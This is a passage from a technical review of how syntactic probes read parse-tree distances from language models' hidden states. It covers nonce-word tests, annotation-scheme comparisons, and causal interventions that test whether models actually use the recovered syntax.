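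Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several other causes, including the probe's training data. Links between neighbours are the most common kind in the treebank, so when the hidden states leave a pair's syntactic distance unclear, the probe can reduce its average error by predicting a small distance for nearby words. This would explain why an attractor beside the verb is so misleading. The polar probe's recovery fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's on the same hidden states and sentences, so at least some of the decline must come from the probe. But if short links in the training data were the whole explanation, recovery of clausal complements should also fall with distance, and it doesn't.

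Alternatively, models may encode syntax in a curved, non-linear form that a linear map would distort. The hyperbolic probe's larger gains on longer links fit this idea, but they may come from the probe rather than the model. The nearly flat result for clausal complements is also evidence that linear probes don't generally fail on long links.

The models themselves may also represent long links less accurately. Attractors affected BERT-large less, perhaps because its attention reaches in both directions, so the choice of model seems to matter. But the models probably don't fail completely to connect distant subjects and verbs. The normally trained RoBERTa chose the right verb form between 88% and 93% of the time with one to four attractors. It could have done this by tracking the subject's number without representing the whole tree, so these scores don't show that it represents long syntactic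 distances accurately.

Of the possible explanations for the attractor errors, the training data has the most support and a non-linear code has the least. Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training probes on controlled sentences with more long links. If the decline shrank on new constructions with the same hidden states, the training data would explain the part that disappeared. If the decline remained, the cause could be the form of the probe, the tree-building step or the model.

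## Do the probes measure syntax, word meaning or one annotation scheme?

A probe might use word meaning, as well as word order, as a substitute for syntax, since hidden states carry a great deal of information about meaning. Someone who knew what "chef", "baked" and "pizza" mean, but no grammar, could guess that "chef" and "pizza" both go with "baked". Relations with more varied head words are harder to recover, which suggests that a probe's success depends partly on the particular words.

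### Invented words

Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested whether probes rely on word meaning as well as grammar. They trained probes on ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank, then replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences with invented words that had the right grammatical endings, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". For example, "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" might become "The clorfs to the thrab are drusk". The parse tree stays the same, so a probe that relied only on grammar should do equally well on both versions.

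They used two probes on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They scored the structural probe by distance correlation and Hall Maudslay and colleagues' parser, which uses the same distance function, by UUAS.

All three models did worse on the invented words with both probes. With the parser, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points. *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Chervenak's later study of the same problem, gives BERT's scores as 78.9% and 67.1%, a drop of 11.8 points, so GPT-2 and RoBERTa must have lost about 17 on average. BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined context-free word vectors with position vectors.

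The structural probe's lead was much smaller. The strongest simple baseline ignores the words and predicts, for each sentence length, the tree made from the most common links in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. The baseline scores the same on both versions of the sentences, so BERT's correlation fell by 0.041 and RoBERTa's by 0.057. GPT-2 ended at 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

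Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained on ordinary sentences, where meaning helps predict the syntax, so they may have learned to rely on meaning even if the hidden states also contained a purely grammatical signal. Training the probes on invented words would have been a fairer test, but there weren't enough of these words to do it.

Chervenak also objects that the models had never seen the invented words. Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar input rather than missing meaning. The way the researchers extracted the vectors may have made this problem worse. When a tokenizer split a word, they used only the first piece's hidden state. Invented words are likely to be split, and the grammatical ending would then often be in a later piece. GPT-2's hidden state for the first piece can't reflect a later ending, unlike BERT's, which may be one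 reason GPT-2 did so badly.

### Real words in senseless sentences

Nonsensical sentences made of real words avoid the problem of unfamiliar words. Chervenak replaced the content words of Penn Treebank sentences with others from the same detailed grammatical category, turning "The company is being acquired" into "The freezer is being adjourned". Each sentence had ten versions, and the test used the one whose words were least likely to occur together.

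The structural probe's UUAS on BERT fell from 76.4% to 52.4% on 500 sentences. On 68 sentences that two human raters both accepted as matching the original structure, it fell from 78.2% to 56.6%. These drops are about twice as large as BERT's drop with invented words, although the two studies used different probes and treebanks. The 52.4% score is also close to the adjacent-word baseline of 48.9%.

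Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023). They replaced content words in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian treebanks with words that had appeared elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same relation to their head and the same kinds of dependents, so a verb without an object could not replace one with an object. Further rules corrected details such as the choice between "a" and "an".

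In a small check, annotators judged 78% of the English nonsense sentences grammatical, compared with 36% of those made by an older method that ignored dependency relations. The nonsense sentences were also harder for language models to predict than the originals, which confirms that the replacements had disrupted the usual word combinations.

Arps and colleagues then took the labelled probe from Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, trained it on ordinary sentences and tested it on both kinds. The table shows how often it found the correct head with multilingual BERT and with mGPT, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right.

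| Language | BERT: ordinary (%) | BERT: drop (points) | mGPT: ordinary (%) | mGPT: drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

The probe kept most of its accuracy in every case. Accuracy fell more for mGPT than for BERT in all five languages, perhaps because a left-to-right model has less context to use when the words don't fit together. In English-only models, it fell by 3.6 points for both RoBERTa and GPT-2.

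It's unclear why BERT lost 24 points in one study and about 4 in the other. Chervenak chose the oddest of ten versions, whereas Arps and colleagues chose replacements at random. Damaged grammar may also matter, because the probe did worse when Arps and colleagues matched replacements only by part of speech. But Chervenak also matched grammatical categories closely, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The smaller estimate has more evidence behind it, since it comes from complete test sets in five languages and barely changed when Arps and colleagues repeated the English experiment with other random choices.

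Word meaning therefore contributes to a probe's score, but probably not most of it. The rest may not come from a representation of the tree, because nonsense sentences keep their function words, word endings and word order, which the probe could be using instead.

### Moving the head from "rusty" to "are"

Even a probe unaffected by word meaning would depend on the trees used to train it. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), an alternative to Universal Dependencies, gives function words a larger role. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", SUD makes "are" the root instead of "rusty" and attaches both "keys" and "rusty" to "are".

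This change alone alters 10 of the 21 distances in the sentence, because it moves each of the five words in "the keys to the cabinet" one step closer to "are" and one step further from "rusty". SUD also makes "keys" the head of "to" and "to" the head of "cabinet", which changes more distances.

| Pair | Universal Dependencies | Only the root moved | Full SUD tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys–are | 2 | 1 | 1 |
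| keys–rusty | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| keys–to | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| keys–cabinet | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| cabinet–are | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| cabinet–rusty | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A probe that recovered the Universal Dependencies tree perfectly would score only 67% against the SUD tree, because the two trees share four of their six links. Linking each word to the next would also score 67%.

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained structural probes on both schemes in 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language. They combined the distance and depth probes to measure how often the predicted head was correct.

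On average, both BERT and ELMo fitted Universal Dependencies better than Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). The advantage appeared from layer 3 in BERT and in the second layer of ELMo. In BERT it reached 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. It exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese. SUD fitted better for Basque, while neither scheme fitted clearly better overall for Finnish, Korean and Turkish.

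The height of the trees is a better explanation for this result than a bias towards nearby words. The longest path down from the root averages 4.2 edges in Universal Dependencies and 5.9 in SUD, because SUD replaces direct links with chains like keys–to–cabinet. This height rises from 4.4 edges to 8.2 in Japanese, but only from 3.0 to 3.4 in Turkish. Across the 13 languages, the increase correlated at 0.82 with the advantage for Universal Dependencies. A bias towards nearby words can't explain the result, because links are slightly shorter in SUD, at 3.00 words on average compared with 3.14.

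To check whether SUD trees are simply harder to learn, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers and let the training update BERT's weights too. The parsers found the correct head for 89.9% of words with Universal Dependencies and 89.6% with SUD, and the difference was not statistically significant. Cutting every treebank to the size of the smallest one didn't change which scheme the probes recovered more accurately.

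The preference may therefore come from the probe as much as from the model. Taller trees contain longer distances, and errors grow with distance in the random arrangement that Coenen and colleagues described. A squared-distance probe could do worse on SUD's taller trees even if the hidden states contained enough information for both schemes. The comparison shows which scheme is easier to recover with this probe, but it doesn't show which one BERT uses.

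### Clause size under one dependency tree

A probe trained on one annotation scheme may also respond to structure that the scheme leaves out. Researchers test for this by comparing sentences in which the dependency distance between two words stays the same while another kind of structure changes.

Kennedy, in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT’s Word Representations* (2025), applied Hewitt and Manning's probe for layer 16 of BERT-large to questions like these:

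- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three questions, "what" is the object of "eat", so the dependency distance between them is 1. Minimalism, a theory of grammar developed by Noam Chomsky, gives the questions different constituency trees. The embedded clause is smallest after "see" and largest after "think". In Kennedy's trees, the path from "what" to "eat" has about 11, 13 and 15 edges, respectively.

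The probe linked "what" to "eat" in only 4,034 of 18,252 questions. It had been trained on newspaper text, which contains few questions of this kind. Kennedy analysed only the 4,034 linked questions, using a regression to estimate the effect of clause type while controlling for the number of words between "what" and "eat".

The clearest difference was between finite clauses like "he ate", which have a tensed verb, and the other two types. With the same number of words in between, the fitted distance was 0.17 to 0.19 greater for finite clauses than for infinitival ones like "him to eat". Kennedy acknowledges that the model might be sensitive to finiteness rather than clause size, but argues against this because infinitival clauses also differed significantly from bare ones like "him eat". However, the direction of that difference depends on the number of words in between. The fitted distance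 is 0.05 smaller for infinitival clauses than for bare ones with five words, about equal with seven, and 0.07 larger with ten. The results therefore support an effect of finiteness more clearly than an ordering by clause size.

*Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* (Kennedy, 2025) used a cleaner contrast, between "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". These sentences have the same word order and dependency tree. In Minimalism, though, "wanted" takes a larger clause than "seemed", with a silent subject inside it. The experiment used 33,120 sentences and eight models from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families.

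| Pair | Dependency distance | Average with verbs like "seem" | Average with verbs like "want" |
|---|---|---|---|
| they–annoy | 2 | 1.82 | 2.04 |
| they–him | 3 | 2.76 | 2.98 |
| they–to | 3 | 2.74 | 2.86 |
| annoy–him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The last pair is a control, because both words are inside the embedded clause. The other distances were all greater with verbs like "want", as the theory predicts. The extra structure should also separate "they" and "to", but the effect for that pair was statistically significant in only two of the eight models.

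Another possible explanation is verb meaning. In "They wanted to annoy him", the people have two roles, as the ones who want something and the ones who would do the annoying. If "seemed" replaces "wanted", they have only the second role. Kennedy accepts that the probe may be responding to this difference and argues that syntax and meaning can't be fully separated here.

### Three kinds of clause in 13 models

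Chen and Chin used the same three question types, with 1,000 examples of each. They trained a probe for every layer of their 13 models and measured the distance from the embedded subject to its verb ("him" to "eat", or "he" to "ate") and to "what".

Compared with the bare clause, the predicted distance between subject and verb was smaller in the finite clause and larger in the infinitival one. Both effects appeared in all 13 models, at most layers in each. The typical change ranged from −0.10 to −0.29 for finite clauses and from +0.08 to +0.31 for infinitival ones, relative to distances of about 2 to 3 in the bare clauses.

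Linear distance could explain the increase, because "to" comes between "him" and "eat", but not the decrease, because the pronoun and verb are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate".

Agreement and word frequency are more plausible alternative explanations. Only the finite clause has a subject form like "he" with a tensed verb. The verbs are all in the simple past, which has the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the probe can't be matching number, but it could be responding to case and tense. "He ate" is presumably more common than "him eat". Chen and Chin found that the distance shrank for all 20 embedded verbs in 11 models and for at least 18 in the other two, so a few common phrases can't explain the result. Frequency could still have a general effect, because for any verb, the past tense may follow "he" more often than the bare form follows "him".

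The questions also use different first verbs, "think" and "expect", which differ in meaning. To control for this, Chen and Chin compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The distance between subject and verb was larger in the infinitival clause in all 13 models, typically by 0.19 to 0.39.

So the meaning of the first verb doesn't explain why infinitival clauses have larger distances than finite ones, but the extra "to" could. Linear distance can't explain smaller distances in finite clauses than in bare ones, but the control gives weaker support for that difference. The finite distance was smaller than the bare-clause baseline in nine models and slightly larger in four. The baseline still used verbs like "see" because "expect" can't take a bare clause.

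### Swapping the verb inside the model

Activation patching removes several of these confounds. Chen and Chin ran a model on a question such as "What did she expect him to eat?" and replaced the hidden state for "expect" in an early layer with the hidden state for "think" from a matching question. The later layers then processed "him to eat" as if it followed "think", although the text hadn't changed. They also did the reverse, patching the hidden state for a verb like "expect" into a finite question.

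If the first verb determines the pattern, inserting "think" should increase the distance between "what" and "him" and reduce the distance between "him" and "eat". Inserting "expect" should do the opposite. In Llama-3.1-8B, inserting "think" changed the two distances by +0.22 and −0.37, and inserting "expect" changed them by −0.41 and +0.49. Replacing a verb with another of the same type changed the distances by at most 0.07 in that model.

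All four changes had the predicted sign in 8 of the 13 models. In three others, both distances changed as predicted in only one of the two directions. In the remaining two, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance between "what" and the embedded subject changed contrary to the prediction in both directions. The scoring was fairly generous because it counted only the largest significant change within a band of up to three neighbouring layers.

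The words "him", "to" and "eat" stayed in place, so their order, form and frequency can't explain the changes. The first verb's hidden state evidently affects how later layers represent the embedded clause. The experiment doesn't show what kind of structure that effect involves.

### Phases, or where the pronoun attaches

Chen and Chin explain their results with phase theory, a part of Minimalism in which speakers build a sentence in chunks called phases. Once a phase is complete, later steps can reach only its outer edge. A question word that starts inside an embedded clause must therefore move to the front in stages, stopping at each edge. On their analysis, "what" crosses one phase boundary in the bare question, two in the infinitival one and three in the finite one. This would explain why it was furthest from the embedded subject in finite questions.

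The theory puts a phase boundary between the subject and its verb in both the infinitival and the finite clause. The finite clause is also a phase, and it contains both words. Chen and Chin propose that words in the same phase have more similar hidden states, and that in finite clauses this effect outweighs that of the boundary.

Phase theory doesn't describe hidden states or determine which of the two effects should be stronger. If the finite distance had grown, the same account could have explained that by the boundary. Chen and Chin present the theory as one possible explanation and the opposite signs as their main finding.

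A simpler explanation may be that the dependency distance was not constant. The researchers treated "him" as the subject of "eat" in all three questions. They confirmed this with spaCy, an automatic parser that follows a different scheme, and dropped the verbs "convince" and "require" because spaCy treated the noun phrase after them as an object.

The probes, however, were trained on Universal Dependencies trees. In the example "Sue asked George to respond to her offer" on the Universal Dependencies *xcomp* page, "George" is the object of "asked", two edges from "respond". In Kennedy's dependency trees, "him" has the same analysis after "see" and "expect". In a 2018 GitHub discussion, contributors to the English Web Treebank counted 903 cases with both an object and an *xcomp* complement. Some involved "make" and "let", two of the four verbs in the bare questions.

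The table shows how the distances depend on these choices. The last row assumes that the probe wrongly links "what" to the first verb.

| Pair and analysis | see him eat | expect him to eat | think he ate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb, "him" attached to "eat" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subject–verb, "him" attached to the first verb | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| what–subject, "him" attached to "eat" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| what–subject, "him" attached to the first verb | 3 | 3 | 2 |
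| The same, with "what" also linked to the first verb | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If "him" attaches to the first verb, an ordinary dependency probe should predict a smaller distance between subject and verb in the finite clause. The extra "to" could then account for the larger distance in the infinitival clause. Together, dependency distance and linear distance would explain the opposite signs without phases. The measured decrease is much less than one edge, so the probe would have to register the difference only partly, which is plausible for probes that recover between 56% and 67% of links.

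The distance between "what" and the embedded subject is harder to explain in this way. If "what" is correctly linked to "eat", this distance should be smallest in the finite question, but it was largest there in all 13 models. The last row of the table fits that result. Kennedy's probe failed to link "what" to "eat" in 78% of questions, so Chen and Chin's probes may have made a similar error, though nobody has shown that they did.

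The same explanation could cover the patching results. Inserting "think" may lead the model to treat "him" as the subject of "eat" instead of the object of "expect". That would shorten one distance, and it would lengthen the other if the probe links "what" to the first verb. Retraining the probes on trees that attach "him" to "eat" in all three questions would help separate the explanations. If the finite distance still shrank, the choice of annotation could no longer explain it.

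## Does the model use the distances that can be read from it?

A probe can recover a distance that the model never uses. Some directions in a hidden state strongly affect later layers and others barely do, and training a probe on parse trees doesn't make it favor the directions that strongly affect later layers.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how much the information that can be read from a model can differ from the information the model uses. They moved hidden states in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters along directions associated with each of 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust. The change in the probability of the concept's words is roughly a product of three factors: how strongly the output responds to any movement in that direction, how much room the context leaves for those words to become more likely, and whether the movement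 favours those words over others.

Shafran and Geva found that the model's output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions in a typical hidden state, about 1% of the total, and that these directions changed with the context. The directions that linear probes found had only 38% more influence on the output than random ones. When the probes were restricted to the sensitive directions, detection accuracy fell by only 3%, while the probes steered the output 17% to 118% better, depending on the model. Shafran and Geva didn't study syntactic distance, but a structural probe could also find directions that have little influence on the output, because it too is trained without using the output.

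To test whether models use these distances, researchers either compare many models to see whether those whose syntax trees can be read more accurately also handle grammar better, or change the hidden states inside one model to see whether its predictions change.

### Thirty-two models and a test of grammar

Agarwal and colleagues made the largest comparison across models. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not. One pair is "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model succeeds if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The pairs fall into 67 sets covering 13 grammatical phenomena.

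The researchers trained three syntactic probes on Penn Treebank sentences that an automatic parser had annotated with Universal Dependencies. Two were the structural probe and its orthogonal variant. The third, a head-word probe, used distances between mapped vectors to choose each word's head. They applied each probe to the grammatical BLiMP sentences and fitted a line through the 32 models' results:

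accuracy = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × probe score.

They also trained a control probe to predict a non-syntactic quantity, the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words in a sentence that have the same part of speech. GloVe is an older set of context-free word vectors. The control was meant to detect cases where a model does well on both syntactic probes and BLiMP because its hidden states are generally better.

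The table gives R², adjusted for the number of predictors, with p-values in brackets. A slightly negative value means the probe explained nothing. The p-values for individual phenomena include a correction for testing 13 of them.

| BLiMP sentences | Structural | Orthogonal | Head-word | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.049 (0.117) | 0.035 (0.157) | −0.033 (0.998) | 0.032 (0.165) |
| Anaphor agreement | 0.268 (0.019) | 0.364 (0.002) | 0.005 (1.0) | 0.005 (1.0) |
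| Subject–verb agreement | 0.007 (1.0) | 0.014 (1.0) | 0.041 (1.0) | 0.151 (0.178) |
| Filler–gap dependencies | −0.033 (1.0) | −0.027 (1.0) | −0.028 (1.0) | −0.016 (1.0) |
| Irregular forms | −0.029 (1.0) | −0.016 (1.0) | −0.026 (1.0) | 0.299 (0.009) |

None of the syntactic probes predicted overall accuracy. They also failed to predict accuracy on subject–verb agreement and on filler–gap dependencies, which link a word like "what" to the verb it belongs with. Tree distance should be most useful for these two phenomena.

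The one exception was anaphor agreement, the matching of words like "themselves" to the noun they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this result because the control probe, which was for word-vector distances, similarly predicted skill with irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken". The syntactic probe's success with anaphor agreement may therefore also have little to do with syntax.

This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the result. The control probe didn't predict anaphor agreement, and adding it to the regression only changed the structural probe's coefficient from 0.165 to 0.168. A better reason for doubt is that most models were close to perfect on anaphor agreement, so small differences between them determined the fit.

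### Looking for the link that matters

A score for the whole tree includes many links unrelated to the error in a BLiMP pair. Agarwal and colleagues therefore chose four difficult sets of pairs and checked only the critical link, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina". In three of the four sets, whether the link was recovered matched whether the model got the pair right only 40% to 60% of the time in most models.

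That is about what we would expect if the probe's success and the model's success were unrelated. If a probe finds the link in 70% of sentences and the model gets 60% of pairs right, independent outcomes would match 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time.

The experiment's design may explain part of this result for the agreement sentences. Of the 32 models, 21 are left-to-right, so they compute the probability of "aggravate" from the hidden state of the previous word, "vase". The probe measures the distance between "prints" and "aggravate" using the hidden state of "aggravate", which these models compute only after assigning that probability. This distance therefore can't affect the verb's probability, although it could affect the words that follow.

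The researchers also compared sentences within each model. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher UUAS on the pairs they got right than on the pairs they got wrong.

### What a missing correlation can show

The overall result is only weak evidence against a relationship. An adjusted R² of 0.049 with 32 models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so there are fewer than 32 independent cases.

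The scores also covered a narrow range. Most models had a UUAS between about 65% and 80% and an overall BLiMP accuracy between about 78% and 86%. If all the models used syntactic distance about equally well, the remaining differences in accuracy could come from other skills, and accuracy would not correlate with UUAS.

Models may also use syntax in a form that these probes miss. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) subtracted the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones. The resulting direction helped separate new grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models, and it often worked for kinds of error not used to find it. The method needs no parse trees, so a model could have this information even if a tree probe does badly on it. But this result, too, shows only that the information can be read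 from the hidden states, not that the model uses it.

A model could depend on a representation even if the quality of that representation doesn't explain the differences between models, so Agarwal and colleagues go too far when they argue that their negative finding pre-empts the question of whether models use what probes find. A strong correlation between probe scores and grammar wouldn't have proved use either, since better training could improve the two separately. The study does show that a probe's UUAS is a poor substitute for testing a model's grammar directly.

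### Moving hidden states towards another parse

Interventions avoid the need to compare models. Chen and Chin's patching experiment changed hidden states and measured the effect on later distances, but not on predictions. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) measured the effect on predictions, using sentences with two possible parses.

One of their sentences was "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If the boy and the dog were both falling, the missing word is "were", and "boy" and "dog" are directly linked. If the woman saw the boy and only the dog was falling, the missing word is "was", and the two nouns are 3 steps apart.

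The researchers first trained a probe on one layer of BERT-large. They then ran the ambiguous sentence up to that layer and calculated the probe's error relative to one of the two parses. Keeping the probe fixed, they repeatedly adjusted the hidden states to reduce that error:

z′ ← z′ − η∇L(p(z′), s′),

where z′ is the altered hidden states, p is the probe, s′ is the chosen parse, L is the error and η sets the step size. Finally, they passed the altered states through the remaining layers. If the model uses the information that the probe reads, the parse with both animals falling should make "were" more likely.

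Edits made with distance probes changed BERT's predictions. With a three-layer non-linear probe, editing any layer from 4 to 21 to match the plural parse made plural verbs more probable than editing it to match the singular parse. In sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the choice of parse similarly affected whether BERT preferred an adverb, such as "suddenly", or a noun or pronoun. A linear version of the distance probe also worked, but less well. Edits made with a probe for depth in the tree had no consistent effect.

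Comparing two parses of the same sentence helps rule out general damage from the editing, which should affect both parses. But the edits could change something other than distance. Probes for syntactic distance seem to rely partly on grammatical number, so an edit towards the plural parse might only mark the subject as plural. The sentences about the vet are less open to this objection because the choice there isn't between singular and plural.

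Tucker and colleagues found no consistent effect in a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. Which layer they edited mattered more than which parse they used, even though probes recovered syntax from this model well.

### Two copies of the same information

A model may use syntax even if an intervention fails to change its prediction. Suppose each hidden state contains two copies of the information about the syntax tree, and the later layers use copy A while the probe reads copy B. An edit guided by the probe changes only copy B, so the parse recovered by the probe changes while the model's prediction stays the same.

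Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, looked for such redundancy in BERT-base. They estimated how much information about a word's depth in the tree each half of a hidden state contained, and how much the whole contained. The estimates were 2.2 and 2.6 nats for the halves (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), but only 2.7 for the whole. If the halves had held separate information, the total would have been 4.8.

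Their solution was a dropout probe. During training, they set a random selection of the hidden state's components to zero, with a new selection for each batch of examples. A probe that relied on copy B alone would fail whenever copy B's components were zeroed, so the dropout probe has to learn to use both copies. Edits guided by this probe change both.

In the original BERT model, an ordinary depth probe had little or no effect, but adding dropout made it effective. Dropout also made the edits work in the question-answering model. Given "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", the model was more likely to include the men in its answer when the edit favoured the parse in which the men were tall. The effects were smaller for sentences with ambiguous relative clauses or prepositional phrases. The dropout probes were slightly worse parsers than ordinary probes, so better parsing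 doesn't explain their success.

This reversal is a reason to be cautious about negative results, including those from 2021. It also shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the probe works for interventions.

The researchers also edited the question-answering model towards the correct parse of sentences such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", and its answers improved. The result shows that the model can use structural information supplied to it, but not that it normally computes that information well enough to rely on it.

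For two other versions of BERT, which classified whether one sentence follows from another, no edit shifted the probabilities by more than 1 percentage point. Both models predicted that the second sentence followed from the first in every ambiguous example, with or without edits. They may not use syntax for this task, or they may have been too strongly biased toward that answer for the edits to change it.

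### Parses of unfinished sentences

Models that generate text have to predict the next word before the sentence is complete. In "Even though the band left the party", "the party" could be the object of "left" or the subject of the next clause, as in "Even though the band left the party went on".

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, studied such sentences in GPT-2. Reading "went" can't change the hidden states already computed for "left" and "party". But according to a structural probe, "went" is closer to "party" than "left" is, and the minimum spanning tree then drops the link between "left" and "party".

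A spanning tree can't represent an unfinished parse, so Eisape and colleagues trained probes to predict the actions of a parser that reads one word at a time. The parser keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step it either links the top two trees, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word. Their geometric probe calculates the probability of moving on from the predicted syntactic distance d between the two trees' root words:

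P(next word) = σ((d − τ)/β).

Here σ turns any number into a probability, τ is a threshold, and β controls how sharply the probability changes around τ. The greater the distance, the less likely the probe is to link the words. A second probe used a small neural network instead of distances, and a third worked without an explicit stack.

The researchers then edited GPT-2's hidden states towards one parse or the other. With the neural-network probe, edits to several layers of both the smallest and the largest GPT-2 changed the predictions as expected. The biggest effect was in layer 2 of the smallest model, where continuations like "went on" became about 8 times as likely. (The paper also gives this as 3 nats, but that would be a factor of 20, while a factor of 8 is 3 bits.) Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

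Edits guided by the other two probes did not change predictions in the expected way. The geometric probe's failure matters most here because it was the only probe based on syntactic distance. GPT-2 appears to use something related to the parse, but this experiment gives no evidence that it uses distance. The researchers trained the probes for these edits with dropout, which makes redundancy a less likely explanation for the failure.

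### Roles instead of distances

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) object that Eisape and colleagues' probe assumes a parsing procedure that a language model is unlikely to follow. They instead looked for the model's own features using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features out of many thousands.

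Researchers found features in Pythia-70m, a small left-to-right model, that respond to subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Given "After the politician signed the bill", the model assigned a higher probability to a comma than to "was", which fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill. The researchers then switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and moved the end-of-clause signal back to "signed". This made "was" more probable than a comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

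This is good evidence that the model uses syntactic information about grammatical roles, but a feature can mark "bill" as an object without encoding how many steps separate it from any other word. Features for both readings were usually active at once, and a probe based on Eisape and colleagues' design also gave both readings some probability.

The role features had little influence on a different task. Hanna and Mueller asked a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, questions about complete sentences, such as whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled". The features behind its answers had almost no overlap with those behind its next-word predictions, and changing the next-word features barely affected the accuracy of its answers. A model can therefore use syntax for one task but make little use of it in another.

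*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) compares two kinds of edits to internal representations in tasks that involved making sentences passive and changing verb tense. Edits that respected sentence structure achieved high accuracy, while those that respected only word order did poorly. This counts against an account of these tasks based only on word order, though the edits again concerned words' roles rather than the distances between them.

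### Redirecting attention

One way a model could use the short tree distance between a subject and its verb is through attention heads that connect the two. The smallest GPT-2 has four heads that tend to attend from a verb to its subject, even when another noun is closer. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced these heads to attend to the wrong noun.

They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which could continue with "blooming" if the subject is the flower or "made" if it is the bed. They first calculated P, the share of the two words' combined probability that went to the one that fits the true subject. They then placed it on a scale between two reference sentences:

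subject preference = (P − P<sub>bed</sub>) / (P<sub>flower</sub> − P<sub>bed</sub>),

where P<sub>flower</sub> and P<sub>bed</sub> are the shares after "The flower is" and "The bed is". If these were 90% and 10%, and P was 70%, the preference would be 0.75. A value of 1 means that the model behaves as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 means that it behaves as if the bed were.

The model's average preference for the true subject fell from 0.94 to 0.72 when all four subject–verb heads attended only to the wrong noun, but it still usually preferred the true subject. Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12.3% of simulations, so the difference was not significant at the researchers' 5% threshold. On a measure that included every possible next word, random heads had a larger effect in 3.5% of simulations, which made the difference just significant.

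Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also be available elsewhere in the network. The wrong noun, "bed", is one possible source. It comes after "flower", so its hidden state can already contain information about the flower, and a head that attends only to "bed" may still receive it. They also raise the possibility that the heads mattered more earlier in training.

Other heads may have more influence. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying a few attention heads improved performance on a test that requires models to use syntax to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

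### Removing a distance subspace

A more direct test is to remove the directions that a distance probe uses and measure what the model can no longer do. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this for trees in reasoning tasks rather than for sentence syntax. It gives models a small tree of numbered nodes, asks for the path between two of them, and trains probes to predict the nodes' depths and the distances between them.

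Removing the probes' directions from one layer of a model with 14 billion parameters sharply reduced its accuracy at finding paths. On school-level maths problems, where the tree describes how the steps of a solution depend on each other, removing the distance directions lowered accuracy by 5.5 points in a reasoning model and 33.8 points in a chat model. Removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by 2.7 and 6.2 points, respectively.

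But random directions are a weak comparison here. Dawes and colleagues' probes could use only the ten directions in which the hidden states vary most, and removing any of those is likely to do more damage than removing random ones. In the path-finding task, removing the six most variable directions lowered accuracy by about as much as removing the probes' six. Accuracy may therefore have fallen because they removed so much of the hidden state, rather than because they removed distance in particular.

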